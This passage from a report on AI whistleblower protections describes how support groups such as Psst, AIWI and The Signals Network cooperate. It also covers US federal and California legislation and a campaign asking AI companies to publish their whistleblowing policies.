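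**Bringing the experts back.** If the engineer agrees, Psst's lawyer could ask AIWI to introduce the two experts. The grants guide says a lawyer can consult technical experts under privilege. The lawyer should settle terms with the experts before showing them anything confidential. The earlier exchange through Third Opinion would remain unprivileged.

**Reporting.** The engineer might then report to the EU AI Office, which launched a whistleblowing channel in November 2025. AIWI, which advised on the channel, says the channel allows anonymous reports and has strict confidentiality protections. But attorney-client privilege wouldn't cover the report, because it isn't a request for legal advice. A lawyer should read it before the engineer sends it.

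Suppose the company fires the engineer, who then needs $60,000 for a German lawyer and $10,000 for rent and counseling. LASST can't pay the lawyer in a German dispute, and Psst offers only limited help with outside lawyers, so The Signals Network is the main candidate for the $60,000. Psst could consider the $10,000. Neither group promises to pay the full amount. If the dispute were in California, LASST could consider the legal bill, and Psst could still consider the rent and counseling.

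LASST could become an option again if part of the dispute moved to the United States. For instance, if an American parent company sued the engineer in California, the fund's published terms would allow it to consider paying for that defense, but not for the German case.

With the engineer's consent, Psst's lawyer would contact The Signals Network. The first message to its fund needs only a short timeline, the help needed and the goal. The Signals Network treats communications with clients seeking legal advice as privileged and everything else as only confidential. A request for money alone might not be privileged, so the lawyer should describe the dismissal and the bills and leave out the test results.

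## Joint reports, campaigns and positions on the law

Psst's closest documented work with AIWI is a June 2025 report on US law. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) argued that people who build AI need their own federal whistleblower law. Jennifer Gibson and Kristin Brown of Psst wrote it with Karl Koch of AIWI (then called OAISIS), Claudia Wilson of the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, and Abra Ganz of the think tank Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA).

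Psst's other joint positions are signatures, which take far less shared work than writing a report.

| | Psst | AIWI | The Signals Network | Government Accountability Project | LASST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on US law, June 2025 | Coauthor | Coauthor | – | – | – |
| Letter backing the federal bill, June 2025 | Signed | – | Signed | Signed | – |
| Publish Your Policies campaign, July 2025 | Signed | Led it | Signed | Signed | Signed |
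| Letter defending state AI laws, December 2025 | Signed | – | Signed | Signed | – |

Whistleblower Aid's name is on none of the four, though groups stay off joint letters for many reasons besides disagreement. Psst may have joined other statements, particularly in 2026. It is unconfirmed whether Psst has shared a court brief or a public panel with any of these groups.

### The gap in US law

Federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers industry by industry. Workers in aviation, food safety, nuclear power and mining have their own statutes, but AI workers do not. They can try to report a safety concern under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act or the Dodd-Frank Act, which deal with financial wrongdoing.

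Wilson and colleagues use a 2024 complaint by OpenAI employees to show how awkwardly rules against misleading investors fit reports about AI safety. The employees argued that OpenAI had misled investors by failing to keep its public safety commitments. By that logic, an employee who reported a dangerous model would have no protection if the company had made no such commitments.

State law does not reliably protect whistleblowers. According to Wilson and colleagues, 44 states protect workers from dismissal for disclosures in the public interest, but courts have required the worker to identify a specific law that the employer broke. New York's law is broader and covers disclosures about serious, specific risks to public health or safety.

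There is some evidence that AI workers want a new law, but not much. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2024 asking for a "right to warn". The report also quotes an anonymous AIWI survey, without giving the number of respondents. One respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A new law would help that person less than someone who gets fired, because subtle retaliation is hard to prove.

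### What the authors want in a law

Wilson and colleagues set out seven requirements:

1. Employers may not adopt policies that stop employees from telling the company or the government about a suspected breach of state or federal law, a significant risk to public welfare, or a broken public commitment.
2. Employers may not retaliate against people who make such disclosures, or who refuse work that they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a significant risk to the public.
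3. The protections extend to contractors, unpaid advisors, board members and interns, and to anyone who helps a whistleblower, for example by finding legal or technical support.
4. Nondisclosure agreements, and agreements to settle future disputes by private arbitration, cannot block these disclosures.
5. Whistleblowers may share trade secrets with oversight bodies, but not with the public.
6. If the Labor Department has not decided a retaliation complaint within 180 days, the whistleblower may take it to a jury in federal court.
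7. Companies must tell employees about these rights.

An employee would need only a reasonable belief, so the law would also protect people who are honestly mistaken. Once the employee has made an initial case, the employer would have to prove that a dismissal had nothing to do with the disclosure. This burden matters when the two sides give different reasons for a dismissal and outsiders can't tell who is right. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes such a case, in which a senior OpenAI safety executive lost her job in January 2026, weeks after objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a colleague, which she denies.

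The protection for helpers could cover Psst's lawyers and AIWI's experts. Psst and The Signals Network both help clients deal with the press, but even a law that included everything on the list would not protect disclosures to journalists.

### The trade-secret objection

The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against bills containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose their trade secrets. However, Anthropic openly backed one such bill, California's SB 53.

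Wilson and colleagues argue that a warning often doesn't need to include a secret. For example, the finding that a model is dangerous may not be a trade secret even if the technique used to train it is. If the whistleblower needs a secret as evidence, the law can limit who receives it. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act already lets people give secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer when they suspect a violation of law. Wilson and colleagues would extend that exemption to significant risks that are still legal.

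They also cite a federal safety rule for hazardous chemicals, which makes employers share trade secrets during accident investigations and audits. The comparison is imperfect because under that rule the employer hands over the information and can ask for a confidentiality agreement, whereas a whistleblower decides alone what to disclose. Their stronger answer is to restrict who can receive the information. Some risk of a leak from a government office would remain. They consider it highly unlikely that such a leak would benefit a competitor, but they do not try to measure the risk.

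### Boeing and the case for acting together

The report's case study is aviation, where workers have 90 days to file a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department's safety agency. The agency took nearly four years to investigate a complaint from John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower. His deposition began another three years later, and he died by suicide while it was under way. The proposed 180-day limit is a response to delays like these.

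The study also argues for collective action, as Psst does. After the death of another Boeing whistleblower, Joshua Dean, ten more employees came forward. According to Wilson and colleagues, each had seen hazards, but none could tell the whole story "because they were unaware of each other". If they had come forward together, Boeing would have found it harder to dismiss them one at a time. Gibson draws the same lesson from the three Meta insiders.

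The paper cites news coverage for the number of new witnesses but gives no source for the claim that they didn't know about each other. None of the seven requirements deals with group disclosures. The protection for helpers comes closest, because it could shield someone who introduces one worried colleague to another.

### The federal bill

The paper ends by urging Congress to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the Senate bill in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a House version.

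The bill would fill the biggest gap the report identifies. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that it would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if they can't point to a broken law. It would also cover reports of security flaws that could let outsiders steal a company's models or algorithms. The protection would apply to reports made to the government or within the company, but not to the media or watchdog groups, and it probably wouldn't cover highly speculative fears. AIWI's *INSIDE AI #16* lists the remedies for retaliation, including reinstatement, double back pay and legal fees.

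Twenty-two groups, including Psst, the Government Accountability Project and The Signals Network, wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy in June 2025. They asked him to prioritize the bill because his committee has jurisdiction over it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

Legisletter's *S. 1792*, last updated on June 5, 2026, shows no action on the bill since the Senate referred it to Cassidy's committee on May 15, 2025. Later that month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which gave them a better chance of a vote. The amendment's outcome is unconfirmed. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, also dated June 2026, includes a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. As of early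 December 2026, none of these proposals is known to have become law.

Koch and Ganz have kept working on the bill with new coauthors, but without Psst. In July 2026, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) proposed five categories of amendments in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They warned that the bill could fail to protect employees who report violations of state AI law and some evaluators whom companies hire to test their models. The same month, Ganz and Koch (2026) published *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a more general guide to drafting such laws.

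In August, Sayidali and colleagues described three other weaknesses:

- The bill makes a silencing agreement unenforceable but does not punish a company for imposing one, so the agreement can still scare people who don't know their rights.
- It does not protect unpaid outside testers.
- It doesn't clearly stop a company from taking back equity that an employee has already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticize the company.

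In their June 2025 report, Psst and its coauthors had already recommended a ban on adopting silencing policies, protection for unpaid advisors and coverage of state-law violations. The bill they endorsed therefore fell short of their own list. Endorsing it is reasonable if the alternative is no federal protection, but the report doesn't identify where the bill and the list differ.

### California's SB 53 and the fight over state laws

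California acted before Congress when its governor signed SB 53, a law on transparency at frontier AI companies, in late September 2025. The law protects some employees who warn of a catastrophic risk, even when the company has broken no law. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, while the federal bill requires only a "substantial and specific" danger.

SB 53 also protects fewer people than its early supporters wanted. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers such a risk may have no claim under SB 53. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* favors the federal bill over SB 53 because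 it covers more workers and more kinds of disclosure.

It is unconfirmed whether any of the whistleblower groups testified on SB 53 or signed a letter about it before it passed. Three of them defended it afterward, when Congress was considering preemption, the use of federal law to override state law. *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a December 2 letter from the National Whistleblower Center, nine other organizations and seven individuals, asked congressional leaders to leave state AI laws alone. The signers included Psst, the Government Accountability Project, The Signals Network, Kokotajlo and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

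The signers supported the federal whistleblower bill but refused to accept it in exchange for preemption. They mainly argued that a right to report violations means little if Congress has abolished the laws that companies might violate. The argument is sound, but even without preemption, the bill as written may not protect people who report violations of state AI law.

The letter's signers cite as an example Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They argue that no OpenAI employee would have had legal protection for reporting the warning signs outside the company. SB 53 probably wouldn't have protected such an employee, because a danger to one user falls far below its threshold.

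A year later, proposals in Congress had moved closer to the signers' position. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* on December 4 that Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it, none of which would override stronger state laws. There is no evidence that the letter contributed to this change.

### Publish Your Policies

On July 30, 2025, AIWI launched Publish Your Policies at a National Whistleblower Day event on Capitol Hill. The campaign asks AI companies to publish their internal rules on how employees can raise concerns.

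AIWI's *AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies* lists 23 organizations and 10 individuals as supporters. The organizations include Psst, The Signals Network, the Government Accountability Project, LASST, the Whistleblowing International Network and Whistleblower-Netzwerk, as well as CARMA and the Center for AI Policy, two of the organizations behind the June 2025 report.

The campaign's minimum demand, "Level 1", is that companies publish their full whistleblowing policies. A policy should show who can report, what they can report, how the company investigates, how it protects them and when they can go to outside authorities. "Level 2" adds results, such as the number of reports, how the company resolved them and how many whistleblowers later left. AIWI rates only openness, so a company with a bad policy can still reach Level 1.

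AIWI argues that many insiders don't know, understand or trust their employer's internal whistleblowing system, and that asking about it can feel risky. One former insider told AIWI that managers were automatically told which employees had attended training on internal whistleblowing. If a company published its whistleblowing policy, employees could read the rules without alerting anyone.

At the launch, OpenAI was the only one of six companies to get a Level 1 rating from AIWI. It had published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the controversy over its exit agreements. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported in late 2025 that Anthropic would soon publish its own. Anthropic apparently did, since The Information reported in 2026 that OpenAI had updated its policy after "similar steps from Anthropic". It is unconfirmed whether Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or Mistral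 has since published one.

The campaign's influence on Anthropic's decision is hard to judge. Koch welcomed the decision as one that neither regulators nor a scandal had forced. But AIWI had been lobbying companies publicly and privately, and SB 53 had just drawn attention to whistleblowing at AI companies.

No company is known to have publicly explained why it keeps its policy private. Meta and Alphabet did not answer Transformer's questions about publishing theirs. Another company, which Koch declined to name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign, although AIWI had offered to help the company. The trade-secret argument that companies make against legislation would be a weak reason to keep these policies private, since a whistleblowing policy describes procedures and contains no technical secrets.

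OpenAI's 2024 policy shows why outsiders want to read these documents. Transformer found that the policy gave little detail on protections and required reports to go through the company's legal team, which would also defend OpenAI if a whistleblower sued.
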